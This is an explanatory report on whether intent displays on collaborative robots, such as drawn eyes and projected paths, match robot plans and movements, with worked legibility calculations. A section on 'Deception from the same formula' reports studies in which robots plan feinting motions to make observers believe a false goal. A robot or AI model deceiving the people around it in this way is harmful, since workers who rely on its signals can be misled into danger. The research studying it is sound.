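# Do intent displays on collaborative robots faithfully reflect what the robot will do?

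## Intent displays and the ways they can be unfaithful

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot, usually an arm, built to work beside people without a fence. Engineers often fit it with an intent display, which is any signal, other than the movement itself, about what the robot will do next. The display can be eyes on a screen, a light, a line projected on the table or a spoken sentence. People act on the signal, so it matters whether it matches the robot's plan and the movement that follows.

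For example, a worker might stand across a table from a robot arm that is about to reach for one of six coloured squares, each 10 cm wide. A pair of eyes drawn on the robot's screen turns toward the cyan square one second before the arm starts to move. The worker wants a part beside the yellow square and has roughly that one second to judge whether the yellow side will stay clear. If the arm goes to cyan, the eyes have saved the worker some waiting, but if it goes to yellow, they have led the worker to put a hand in its way.

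Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch built this table in a Berlin laboratory, around a Sawyer arm from Rethink Robotics, for *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026). Participants tapped the expected square on a tablet instead of reaching in. The arm took six seconds to reach a square and five to return. On two of the 38 movements, the experimenters made the display point to the wrong square, for instance to cyan while the arm moved to yellow.

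### Why people need to anticipate a cobot

Cobots made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that factories installed in 2023, according to *How robots work alongside humans* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Annual installations of industrial robots of all kinds have since passed 600,000 (IFR, 2026). The European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA) cites a 2024 survey in which 10% of respondents in industry reported cobots at their workplace. Most cobots still work next to people on separate tasks.

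Manufacturing Dive reported that recent revisions of the safety standards no longer label a machine a "cobot" and instead refer to a "collaborative application". The reasoning is that risk depends on the tool, the layout and where people stand as much as on the arm. The risk from an unfaithful display depends on these things too, so a false gaze cue that is only a nuisance above a soft gripper becomes a hazard above a blade.

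People still have to guess what a robot will do next, although safety functions limit the harm from a wrong guess. In one common arrangement, sensors help keep a minimum distance between person and arm, and the arm stops or changes path when someone comes too close. In another, the robot limits its own force and usually stops only after contact. EU-OSHA therefore wants the movements of force-limited robots to be logical and predictable to the operator. For collaborative work in general, it also asks that the start and course of a movement be visible.

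Research on joint action, which studies how partners coordinate their movements, describes more precisely what people need to know. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch use Michael and Pacherie's list of what a partner can be unsure about: whether the other will take part, whether both have the same plan, and how, when and where the other will act. An intent display on a cobot mostly addresses how, when and where the robot will act.

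### The main kinds of display

Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers containing 172 separate signals and found that researchers had no clear shared definition of motion intent. About 54% of the signals concerned a coming motion. The others called for attention, reported the robot's state or asked a person to do something. The kinds that matter most around a cobot are these:

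- A gaze cue is a pair of eyes, real or drawn on a screen, that points toward the robot's next target. A screen face may add expressions.
- A light, such as a coloured LED strip around the base of an arm, can mark a direction or a change of state.
- A projected path is the planned route, shown on the floor or table by a projector or in a headset.
- A headset overlay can also show a see-through copy of the arm where it will end up, or the whole zone in which it will move.
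- Words, spoken or on a screen, can name the target or announce the next step.

Intent displays differ in how much detail they give. A robot's eyes indicate one location but not the route to it, while a projected path specifies every point along the way and so can be wrong in many more ways.

Of the 172 signals, 114 came from the robot or something mounted on it, 50 from a device the person wore or held, and eight from the surroundings. Robotic arms account for 22 of the signals and mobile robots for 129, so the literature on intent displays is largely about machines that drive or fly. The count also includes movements shaped for legibility, meaning how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the robot's goal. These movements are not intent displays in the sense above.

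### From goal to movement

A robot arm's software turns a goal into movement in stages. A person or a scheduling program sets the goal, such as "gripper above the yellow square". A planner computes a trajectory, a timed sequence of arm positions that reaches the goal without hitting anything the sensors have found. A controller turns the trajectory into motor commands.

MoveIt is a software package for planning arm movements. In the simplest arrangement described in its *Hybrid Planning*, the arm executes the whole trajectory in a single run, which suits a place where nothing else moves. For changing surroundings, MoveIt uses two planners. A slow global planner computes a complete route, and a fast local planner follows it during the movement, checks it against new sensor data and sends the actual position or velocity commands. Mobile robots divide planning similarly. *Navigation Servers*,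 from the documentation of the navigation package Nav2, notes that many controllers compute a new local path at every update.

A designer can attach a display at any of these stages. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026) describes one headset system with displays at several of these stages for a Fetch robot, an arm on a wheeled base.

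| What the headset draws | Where the data come from | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow above the destination | The navigation goal | The route, the timing, and whether the robot arrives |
| See-through copy of the arm in its end pose | The last position in the planned trajectory | The way there, and the pose itself if the planner runs again |
| Green path | The global plan, computed once per goal | Any detour around an obstacle missing from the stored map |
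| Blue path | The local plan, recomputed continuously | Whatever happens after the latest update |
| Live copy of the robot | Measured joint positions | Nothing, since it shows only the present |

Displays further down the table give less warning but are more certain. The arrow appears early enough for a person to plan around it, but much can change before the robot gets there. The live copy is nearly always right but gives no warning. Better projectors cannot remove this trade-off, because it comes from the order in which the software makes decisions.

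### Three senses of faithfulness

"The display was right" can mean three different things.

**Match to plan** means that the display agrees with the target or trajectory that the robot's control software holds at the moment of display.

**Match to action** means that the display agrees with what the robot then does.

**Causal faithfulness** means that the displayed content is what actually produces the action, so changing it would change the action.

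Each kind of faithfulness requires different evidence. An engineer can check whether the display matches the plan by comparing the display's log with the planner's. A video of the screen and the arm is enough to check whether the display matches the action. Testing causal faithfulness requires an intervention, such as changing the displayed content and watching whether the arm follows.

The Sawyer display matched both the robot's plan and its action on 36 of 38 movements. But the experimenters could make the display indicate cyan while sending the arm to yellow, so the display did not control the arm. It matched on those 36 movements because someone had programmed it to. A projected line can be more faithful if the software draws it from the same trajectory that the controller executes. The line would still not control the arm, but a change to the trajectory would change both the line and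 the arm's movement.

The distinction also bears on "transparency", which in one common reading, described in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018), covers what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A display that matches the action shows what the robot will do next but may not show why. This gap matters little when the display is a pair of eyes, but it matters a good deal when a robot states its plan in words and gives reasons.

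A display can be faithful in all three senses without being geometrically exact. In an earlier experiment, the Berlin researchers aimed the cues at the true coordinates of the squares, and some participants had trouble telling near squares from far ones. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch therefore exaggerated the difference, which made the angle of the eyes less accurate but the indicated square easier to identify. Faithfulness depends on whether the plan matches what a viewer can learn from the display, in this case one square out of six.

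### A truthful path that the robot does not follow

An intent display can match a robot's plan without matching its actions, or the reverse. This presumably happens most often when the plan changes partway through a movement. *A Hybrid Task-Constrained Motion Planning for Collaborative Robots in Intelligent Remanufacturing* (2024) describes a test in which the plan changed this way. A person moved a box into the path of a UR5e arm during a planned movement, and the planner computed a new path around the box. The person then got in the arm's way. By the end of the run, the arm had changed its posture four times.

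Suppose a projector had drawn the planned path on the table, and the software worked like MoveIt's.

1. At the start, the line and the trajectory are identical, and the display matches the plan.
2. Two seconds later the box lands on the line. Until the sensors register it, the line still shows the current plan, although the arm will never complete it.
3. The local planner detects the coming collision and holds the arm still while the global planner looks for another route. A line left on the table now corresponds to neither a usable plan nor a movement.
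4. The new trajectory arrives, the projector redraws the line, and display, plan and movement agree again.

The line drawn at the start matched the robot's plan but not what the robot then did, although no component had failed. The prediction would have been false even if the projector had been causally faithful throughout, drawing exactly the trajectory that drove the arm. EU-OSHA says a robot may keep its safe distance by taking an alternative path, so a robot that avoids people well will sometimes depart from the path it displayed earlier. It will do so when a person is close, which is when somebody is most likely to be relying on the display.

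How long the error lasts depends on which stage of the robot's planning the display shows. In Tornberg and colleagues' headset system, the green path would keep showing the original route while the blue path would bend around the box. A wearer who saw both would at least have a hint that something had changed.

### Kinds of divergence

A display can diverge from the robot's behaviour in five ways, which call for different repairs.

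A display shows the *wrong target* when the arm goes somewhere else, as in the two false Sawyer movements. This is the main way a gaze cue can be wrong about space, because the target is the only spatial information the eyes give.

A display can show the right endpoint but the *wrong path*. *EVE* (2024) presents an augmented-reality tool for training robots, and an early version drew the gripper's route as a straight line. A person might have rested a hand beside that line, thinking it was safe, when the hand was directly under the gripper's actual path. Three participants in a preliminary study objected that the line did not convey how the robot would move, and the developers replaced it with the precise curve.

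A display can show the right place and route but get the timing wrong, by appearing too late, disappearing too soon or implying the wrong moment. Tornberg and colleagues delete the see-through copy of the arm after a delay taken from the planned trajectory, so if something held up the real arm, the copy could vanish before the arm finished moving. Their arrow disappears once the robot is within a set distance of the goal, because the software receives no message when the robot reaches it. Safety functions also add delays. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) criticises a planner that looks for the shortest path and ignores how the safety system will slow the robot along it. A countdown based on such a plan would reach zero before the arm arrived.

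A display is unfaithful by *omission* when the robot does something that the display leaves out. A line showing the gripper's path doesn't show how the elbow will move, and the UR5e arm had to change posture to get past a person while still heading for its target. Someone watching only the line could be hit by the elbow even though the line was correct at every point. Moving with no signal at all is also an omission.

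Some displays are *decoration*, with no connection to any plan, such as eyes that blink and wander to make a machine look friendly. With six squares, eyes that wandered at random would still land on the right one about once in six movements, and a worker who saw that happen a few times might start to rely on them. More accurate sensors would not help, so the designer has to connect the eyes to the planner or make it obvious that they mean nothing.

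Displays on the same robot can also contradict each other. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, made videos of a four-legged robot with lights, text, sound and expressive movement, and in some videos the signals conflicted. When two signals indicate incompatible moves, at least one is wrong, so each display's accuracy needs to be measured separately.

### Counting divergences

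A divergence rate is the number of cases in which the display and the robot disagree, divided by the number of cases observed. Calculating it requires choosing what counts as a disagreement and what counts as a case.

The numerator depends on which sense of faithfulness is used. The replanning episode above counts as zero divergences if the display is compared with the plan at the moment the line appeared, and as one if it is compared with the action. The numerator also depends on tolerance. For a projected path, someone must decide how far off the line counts as an error, such as 2 cm or 10 cm. Omissions are easy to miss if only the displays shown are counted, because all of them can be correct even when the arm makes a third of its movements with no display.

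The choice of denominator can change the error rate just as much. The Berlin sessions illustrate this, although their two false cues were part of the design and so don't show how often a Sawyer errs in a factory. Two false cues in 38 movements is a rate of 5.3%. Measured by time, the rate is 2.9%, because the false cues covered two six-second reaches, or 12 of the session's 418 seconds (38 cycles of 11 seconds each). The same two errors come to about 17 an hour. A slower arm would lower that hourly figure even if the same share of its movements had false cues.

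Now suppose a worker's hand rests by the yellow square, seven of the 38 movements end there, and the eyes pointed to cyan on one of those seven. The error rate per hazardous movement is then 1 in 7, or 14%. The opposite error, in which the eyes point to yellow but the arm goes to cyan, makes this worker hesitate for a moment but causes no injury. A count per movement gives both errors equal weight, so hazardous movements are the better denominator for safety. They are also the hardest to count, because someone has to record where people's hands were.

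An error rate per second suits continuous displays such as a projected path. If the path is wrong for half a second of a six-second reach, counting errors per movement marks the whole reach as a failure, while counting per second gives an error rate of 8%. Neither measure accounts for whether the arm was far away or a few centimetres from someone's wrist during that half second.

A short trial can't rule out a high error rate, even if no errors occur. If an arm makes 38 movements without a false cue, the true rate of false cues could still be as high as 7.6% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/38)), assuming that errors are independent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 movements without an error, or about nine hours of continuous operation at the Sawyer's pace. If only one movement in six goes where a hand might be, showing the same for those movements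 takes about 55 hours.

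## The theory of legible motion

A false signal does most of its harm when someone believes it before the robot's movement can correct it. The best-developed theory of how people form such beliefs comes from research on movement, not displays. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) treats an arm's path as evidence about its goal and examines how a robot could shape that path so that an onlooker infers the goal sooner.

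Legibility and predictability are different properties of robot motion, though engineers had tended to treat them as one. Motion is legible if an onlooker who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the movement, and predictable if it matches what an onlooker who knows the goal expects. Handwriting can also be predictable without being legible. Someone may expect a friend's diary to be scrawled and still be unable to read it.

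### How an observer infers a goal

The theory is based on psychology's principle of rational action, which holds that people expect a moving agent to reach its goal efficiently. A cost function C measures efficiency by assigning each path a number, such as its length. The predictability score of a complete path is exp(−C), so the path to a goal with the lowest C is also the most predictable.

Legibility involves the reverse inference, from movement to goal. The observer has watched the arm move from its start S to its present position Q and tries to infer which goal G it is heading for. By Bayes' rule, the probability of G given the movement is proportional to the probability of the movement given G, times the prior probability of G.

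Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive the probability of the movement as follows. Take every possible route from S to G and weight each by exp(−cost), which makes wasteful routes improbable but not impossible. The routes that begin with the observed movement hold some share of the total weight, and that share is the probability of the movement given G. Adding up all the routes is hard, so they let the cheapest route stand in for the sum. The result is:

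P(G | S→Q) = P(G) × exp[ V(S→G) − C(S→Q) − V(Q→G) ] / Z

- P(G | S→Q) is the probability the observer gives to goal G after seeing the arm move from S to Q.
- P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G before the arm moved.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V(Q→G) is the cost of the cheapest way to finish, and V(S→G) the cost of the cheapest way to make the whole trip.
- Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

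The expression in brackets is the negative of the detour, which is the extra cost of reaching G by way of the observed movement instead of the best route. A goal's probability falls exponentially as the detour it would imply grows.

The legibility score averages this probability over the movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(A | S→X(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

Here A is the robot's actual goal, X(t) is the arm's position at time t, and T is the duration of the movement. Both integrals run from 0 to T. The weight f(t) shrinks steadily to zero, so early moments count most. A movement that made the goal certain from the start would score 1.

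### A worked example with two squares

The Berlin table from the previous section can serve as an example, with only the yellow and cyan squares as possible targets. The gripper starts 60 cm short of the squares. Yellow is 15 cm to the right of the midline and cyan is 15 cm to the left, and the observer thinks they are equally likely targets. The cost of a path is its length, with one unit for every 5 cm. This unit is illustrative, and it sets how strictly the observer expects the robot to move efficiently.

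Suppose the arm reaches straight for yellow. Halfway there, it has travelled 30.9 cm. Going to cyan from that point would take another 37.5 cm, for a total of 68.4 cm. That is 6.6 cm, or 1.3 units, longer than the shortest route to cyan, which is 61.8 cm. Continuing to yellow adds no extra distance. Since exp(−1.3) is about 0.27, the probability that the arm is reaching for yellow is 1/(1 + 0.27), or 79%.

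The arm can exaggerate its motion by swinging out to 12 cm right of the midline in the first 15 cm of forward travel and to 18 cm right by the halfway point, then coming back in to yellow. At halfway, the detour is 3.7 cm if the arm is heading for yellow but 18.1 cm if it is heading for cyan, so the probability of yellow is 95%.

| Forward progress | Straight reach: probability of yellow | Exaggerated reach: probability of yellow |
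|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 62% | 81% |
| Half | 79% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 95% | 98% |
| End | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If the arm moves forward at a steady speed, these five moments have weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The legibility score is about 0.64 for the straight reach and 0.73 for the exaggerated one. The exaggerated path is 6% longer, and its predictability score is about half that of the straight path.

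Nobody has to program the exaggeration, because maximising the score produces it. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch exaggerated the angle of their robot's eyes by hand, for a similar reason. The penalty can be higher than 6% in practice. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), where a person and a robot shared control of the movement, legible motion lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds.

### What observers made of it

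To test the theory, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a reach toward one of two objects close together. The reacher was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human with the head cropped out so that viewers couldn't use gaze as a cue. Each took either a predictable path or a legible one.

Some participants drew the path they expected the robot to take, watched the video and rated how well the two matched on a scale from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct answer scored higher the earlier it came.

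The legible paths did better on the second task, with a mean of 6.75 against 5.73 for the predictable paths. Random guessing would have given about 2.5. The predictable paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but small. In Dragan and Srinivasa's fuller report of the test, the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in each measure.

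HERB was an exception on predictability, since its legible path matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one. The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One expected the robot to move one joint at a time, and another thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side. The theory needs a single cost function, but each of these people seems to have had a different one.

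The score also becomes unreliable when a planner maximizes it without limit. In the two-square example, the formula would give yellow a probability of 99.7% if the gripper swung three metres to the right in the first quarter of the reach. A real onlooker would more likely think the robot had broken down.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited the path's cost and varied that limit across seven versions of a dot's movement, collecting 297 usable responses. Legibility rose as they relaxed the limit to an intermediate value, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. They were less confident with the least constrained path than with the intermediate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

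Participants in video studies have no stake in how the robot moves. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that legible and predictable motion improved performance, fluency and trust in a physical collaboration task. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) cites a user study in which people significantly preferred legible movement to movement that was only predictable or only avoided obstacles.

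### Deception from the same formula

A robot that can calculate what an observer will believe can also choose a path that makes the belief false. *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) keeps the formula for the observer's inference but uses it to minimise the probability the observer assigns to the actual goal. With two goals, this is the same as maximising the probability of the wrong one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) defines an illegibility score equal to 1 minus the legibility score. Its planner aims for legibility when the observer is classed as a friend and illegibility when the observer is classed as an adversary.

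In the two-square example, a feint follows the mirror image of the exaggerated path toward cyan for the first half, then cuts across to yellow. The probability of yellow is 19% a quarter of the way along, 5% halfway and 40% at three quarters. The legibility score for yellow falls to 0.31.

When Dragan and colleagues asked six novices to draw deceptive paths for a dot, 67% of the paths used the same trick of exaggerating toward the wrong goal. The others mostly wavered between the goals or stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. In tests with online viewers, the exaggerating path fooled more people than the wavering or ambiguous paths did, as the formula predicts. The method also worked in videos of a real arm reaching for one of two bottles. Some viewers kept their false belief even after the arm began to turn away, explaining that the robot was only adjusting the angle of its hand.

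Twelve people then played against the robot in person, trying to guess which bottle it would take and grab it first. After two honest practice rounds, the robot feinted. Seven players thought it had deceived them on purpose, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three put it down to mechanics, such as the arm having to stretch out that way. Ratings of the robot's trustworthiness fell, and ratings of its skill as an opponent rose. With twelve people, these changes are only indicative. But a quarter of the players invented an innocent reason for a deliberate feint, and workers may do the same for a faulty signal and never report it.

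In the last experiment, 51 people each watched a dot move in six rounds. One version of the dot always feinted toward the wrong goal. It fooled everyone in the first round but far fewer people by the sixth, since with only two goals, people can work out the right one from a signal that is always wrong. A version that mixed feints with legible movements toward the real goal fooled people more often over the whole series, because they kept believing it. If intent displays work similarly, one that is usually right and occasionally wrong is harder to guard against than one that is always wrong. However, six rounds with a dot are weak evidence about people who work beside a robot arm for a year.

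### Legible and false

Legibility is defined in terms of the robot's correct goal, but the formula can be calculated for any goal. It measures how early and how strongly an observer will come to believe in that goal, whether or not the belief is true, so a high score doesn't show that a motion is faithful. The feint scores 0.69 for cyan, a false goal, which is higher than the 0.64 that the straight reach scored for yellow, its true goal.

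An experiment can measure legibility without measuring faithfulness. In *Intention Indication for Human Aware Robot Navigation*, Palinko, Ramirez and colleagues showed 30 people videos of a wheeled robot arriving at a hallway junction. The robot signalled its turn with blinking lights, with rotating lights or by swivelling about 30 degrees toward one side. Participants rated the swivel clearest, and nearly all of them read it as the designers intended. But each video ended before the robot turned, so answers were scored against the designers' intended meaning, and the results would have been the same if the robot had then gone the other way every time.

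A movement can also mislead without anyone intending it to. Suppose the arm is making an exaggerated reach for cyan, and halfway there the scheduling program changes the goal to yellow. The arm then cuts across, following the same path as the feint described above. When the goal changed, the person watching was 95% sure of cyan, compared with 79% if the reach had been straight. Legible motion therefore makes a late change of plan more misleading, which is a reason to use it sparingly where robots replan often.

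### Costly movements and free signals

An arm that feints still has to end at its goal, so it travels farther. In the example, the feint is 80 cm long, 29% longer than the direct path, whereas honest exaggeration added 6%. Dragan and colleagues describe this as a symmetry: with two goals, the easier it is for a robot to be legible, the more extra energy it needs to deceive. The deception is also temporary. Under the formula, the probability of yellow rises back above 50% once the gripper crosses the midline and is 99.8% at the end of the reach, the same as for an honest path.

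That limit may not protect a person's hand. In a six-second reach, the gripper would cross the midline about 1.4 seconds before it arrived at yellow, and the person would have to notice the turn and pull back in that time.

A screen has no such limit. Drawn eyes can point at cyan as easily as at yellow, and they can keep pointing at cyan throughout the reach and after the arm has arrived. Nothing in the display's mechanics corrects a false signal, and an observer can't see whether anyone has connected the display to the planner.

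Some movements are nearly free too. The robot in Palinko and colleagues' videos came to a full stop after swivelling, so it could have swivelled left and then turned right at the cost of a small rotation. A movement is costly to fake only if it is already part of carrying out the task. People don't necessarily ask for such signals, either: warehouse workers whose main concern was how robots moved still requested blinkers and never suggested legible motion, according to Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*

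### Where the assumptions give way

The formula divides probability among goals that the robot and the observer both know. If the example had a third square 30 cm to the right of yellow, and the observer knew about it, the formula would give yellow 35% and the new square 63% halfway through the exaggerated reach for yellow. A straight reach would give yellow 58% at the same point. The exaggeration that helped with two goals would therefore lead the observer to infer the wrong goal. Dragan and Srinivasa note that for a goal in the middle of a row, the most legible path is the predictable one. A planner that doesn't know about the extra goal can't make this correction.

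The list can also contain the wrong kind of goal. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide hallway while a mobile robot came the other way. One version of the robot made its destination legible, others made clear which side it would pass on, and a baseline version signalled nothing. The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

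That time was 0.08 seconds for the robot that signalled its destination and 0.28 seconds for the baseline, a difference that was not significant. For the three versions that signalled a passing side, it was between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds. The destination signal was accurate, since the robot did go to the end of the hallway, but the walkers already knew it would and needed to know which side to take.

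In two of the passing-side versions, the robot chose its side based on which way the person seemed to be going, and could change its choice during the encounter. A match between signal and plan is hard to define for such a robot, because its plan depends partly on how the person responds to the signal.

The formula also requires an observer who expects the robot to move efficiently and who judges efficiency by the robot's own cost function. The five answers about HERB count against this assumption. *SLOT-V* (2022) notes that engineers working on legible motion had mostly written the observer's cost function by hand, and proposes learning it from people instead. This should help with a robot's regular co-workers, but a newcomer may still expect something different.

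In the formula, each centimetre of detour counts for less to an inattentive observer. If a unit of cost is 20 cm instead of 5 cm, the exaggerated reach makes yellow only 59% probable at a quarter of the way, down from 81%. Goyal and colleagues tested distraction by having another 45 people listen to a recording and answer questions on a phone while they walked. Their ratings no longer distinguished between the versions of the robot, but their movements still did. The most effective passing-side version settled the encounter 2.35 seconds ahead, compared with 0.81 seconds for the baseline. The benefit did not shrink as the formula would suggest, perhaps because distracted people walked more slowly and had more time. Asking people whether a signal helped them can therefore miss an effect on what they do.

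Finally, the basic score assumes that the observer sees the whole movement, but Yammanuru and colleagues count only the part of the path that each observer can see. By that rule, exaggeration early in a reach helps only the people who were watching at the start. Someone who looks up halfway through and sees only the third quarter of the reach would give yellow 84% if the arm moved straight and 75% if it exaggerated, because by then the exaggerating arm is drifting back to the left.

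### Applying the theory to a display

Bayes' rule applies to a display just as it does to a movement, but the probabilities have to come from a different source. For a movement, the cost function determines how probable each path is under each goal. For eyes on a screen, the cost is the same in every direction, so it can't determine how probable a glance at the cyan goal is when the arm is heading for the yellow one. That probability can only come from a record of how often the eyes have been right.

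With such a record, the formula can predict the effect of a false cue. Suppose the eyes have been right on 36 of 38 movements, as in Berlin, and a worker treats a glance at cyan as 18-to-1 evidence for cyan, but the arm heads for yellow. If the worker combines the two kinds of evidence by Bayes' rule, the movement has to reach odds of 18 to 1 for yellow before it outweighs the eyes. In the two-square example, a straight reach gets there after about 4.5 seconds of a six-second movement, and an exaggerated reach after 3. Legible motion would then correct the false belief a second and a half sooner if the worker is still watching the arm, but someone who has learned to rely on the eyes may well have stopped watching it.

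## How gaze cues, faces and projected paths are produced, and where errors enter

How often a display is right depends on the software and hardware that turn a robot's plan into an image. Drawing eyes and projecting a path onto a table involve different steps, each of which can introduce an error.

### From a target to a pair of eyes

A gaze cue starts as a point in space, such as the centre of the yellow square, with three coordinates measured from the robot's base. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how a two-armed robot at Honda's European research institute turns such a point into eyes on a screen 24 cm wide and 7 cm high. The screen is the front of a motorised head that can pan and tilt.

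1. A program chooses the attention target, which is the point the robot should look at.
2. The software places two imaginary eyeballs behind the screen.
3. It computes the neck and eyeball movements that make both lines of sight meet at the target.
4. It draws each eye where its line of sight crosses the screen.
5. The eyes move quickly and the head follows more slowly, until the screen faces the target.

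One calculation covers both the neck and the eyes, so the robot can nod without its gaze leaving the target.

The designer also has to choose a lead time, which is how long before the arm moves the eyes should move. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) reports the first of the Berlin experiments with the Sawyer arm. The eyes started on the gripper and jumped to the target one second before the arm moved. They then followed the arm for 600 milliseconds before returning to the target, so they were off the target by design for a tenth of the six-second reach. Some participants were still looking down at a tablet during the first jump and may have missed it. In their 2026 experiment, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch removed the arm-following and kept the eyes on the target.

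The Honda robot looked at the plate where it would put an object before its arm began to carry the object there. To test whether people would notice mistakes, Krüger and colleagues made the robot's language model misinterpret certain words. When a person asked for the white plate, for example, the robot could choose the red one and look at it. Its gaze matched its plan and its action, but the software had misunderstood the request. A faithful display gives people a chance to catch this kind of error, and they sometimes stopped the robot before it put the object down.

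### Why a flat screen conveys depth poorly

A viewer has to infer from the drawn eyes which point on the table the robot is looking at. Al Moubayed, Edlund and Beskow (2012), in *Taming Mona Lisa*, explain why this is hard with a flat picture. People see the picture as a separate space viewed from directly in front, wherever they actually stand. Eyes drawn looking straight out therefore seem to look at everyone in the room, as the Mona Lisa's do, and eyes drawn looking 20 degrees to one side seem to look 20 degrees to that side of each viewer.

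This matters when two people share a table with a robot. Suppose the second worker stands 30 degrees around from the first, as seen from the screen. If the explanation is right, the direction the second worker infers is also rotated by 30 degrees. At 80 cm from the screen, the two inferred locations would be about 41 cm apart, so the workers could expect the arm to move to different squares.

The effect disappeared in a five-person test when Al Moubayed and colleagues projected the face onto a head-shaped surface. *ExpressionBot* (2015) also had five people sit around an animated face and judge whom it was looking at. They were right 50% of the time with a flat screen and 88% with a physical face. Both tests were tiny, but the difference between flat and physical faces was large.

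Gaze cues can also misrepresent distance. Real eyes turn inward to look at something close, which slightly narrows the gap between the pupils. Krüger, Oshima and Fang (2024), in *Virtual Reflections on a Dynamic 2D Eye Model Improve Spatial Reference Identification*, copy this effect on a screen. Their software estimates an object's distance from its size in the camera image, then adjusts the gap between the pupils. The estimate depends on the object's real size, so if the software assumes that a 25 cm bottle is 20 cm tall, it will place the bottle 20% too close.

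Even with a correct estimate, a change in the target's distance barely moves the pupils. If a robot face has imaginary eyeballs 12 cm apart and 2 cm behind the screen, a plausible layout, moving the target from 60 to 80 cm in front of the screen changes the gap between the pupils by about 1 mm. Someone across the table is unlikely to notice.

The eyes also move up the screen as the target gets farther away, which is easier to see but still ambiguous. Suppose the eyes are 70 cm above the table and look at a square in the back row, 80 cm away. A viewer who misjudges their direction by 5 degrees sideways will be off by about 9 cm. The same misjudgment up or down gives an error of 13 to 16 cm, because the line of sight meets the table at a slant. If the squares are 10 cm wide, the viewer could easily pick the wrong row. This difficulty led the Berlin researchers to exaggerate their cues.

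Designers have tried several remedies. A screen can shift its picture as the viewer's head moves, but this works for only one viewer at a time. Projecting a face onto a translucent head gives real depth, but bright surroundings can wash out the image. Krüger, Oshima and Fang instead overlay each eye with a live picture of what it is looking at, like a reflection. The viewer no longer has to trace the robot's gaze across the table, but the picture doesn't show why the robot is looking. The robot may be about to reach for a bottle, or it may only have detected it.

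*The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (2023) tested eyes designed for the Sawyer's screen on a computer monitor. The robot's display and the targets appeared in the same picture, so the angle between them stayed constant. This is a good way to compare designs, but the results exclude a geometric error that a real table would add.

People make sizeable errors even when the robot has a physical head and arm. In *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025) had 28 students watch a small humanoid called NICO reach toward one of seven unmarked points on a touchscreen. The robot stopped partway, and the students touched the point where they thought it was heading. They missed by 121 mm on average when the arm had covered 60% of the distance, and by 85 mm at 80%. When the robot only turned its head toward the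 target, the average error was between these two figures, even though the head was aimed correctly.

### What drives a robot's face

A robot's face can change because the robot is about to move, because of its state, or because the change is scripted. Only changes tied to the movement reliably show where the arm will go.

Baxter, a two-armed robot that Rethink Robotics sold before the Sawyer, used both gaze cues and facial expressions. Rethink's founder, Rodney Brooks, told GE that the animated eyes of both robots glance at the place where the arm is about to reach. Baxter's expressions depend on its current status, according to the University of Sheffield's *Baxter Robot*. A worried face could warn that something is wrong, but it wouldn't show where the arm is about to reach.

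The Honda robot's face includes more signals of this second kind. It shows a loading animation while the software processes a request and a smile after the robot completes a task. Both refer to the present or the past. A person who sees the animation can guess little more than that the arm will probably wait a moment.

Customers who write their own programs can replace the factory behaviour. According to Rethink Robotics' developer documentation, any program can display an image of up to 1,024 by 600 pixels as the Sawyer's face. One of the company's sample programs demonstrates the head motor by turning the head left and right to random angles. A passer-by might think the robot is attending to one side of the table.

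Current robots from PAL Robotics, a Spanish manufacturer, offer developers similar freedom. PAL Robotics' *Robot face and expressions* explains that a developer can choose a preset such as "happy" or "confused" for the humanoid ARI or the two-armed TIAGo Pro, and can also set two numbers for how pleasant and how excited the mood is. Gaze direction has its own controls. The sample code simply cycles through the expressions, and a command for "confused" contains no information about the robot's plan.

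### From a planned path to a line

To project a path, the software uses the planned trajectory to compute where the gripper will be at each moment. It then converts those positions from the robot's coordinates to the projector's or headset's and works out which pixels to light.

*SteerUMI* (2026) gives the conversion for a headset that shows a robot's predicted movements:

pixel = Π( K · [I 0] · T · p )

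- p is a point on the path, in the coordinates of the room.
- T moves that point into the coordinates of the headset's camera, using the camera's current position and angle.
- [I 0] keeps the three spatial coordinates and drops a fourth number that the calculation carries along.
- K describes the lens, including its focal length.
- Π divides by the distance to the point, so that faraway things appear small.

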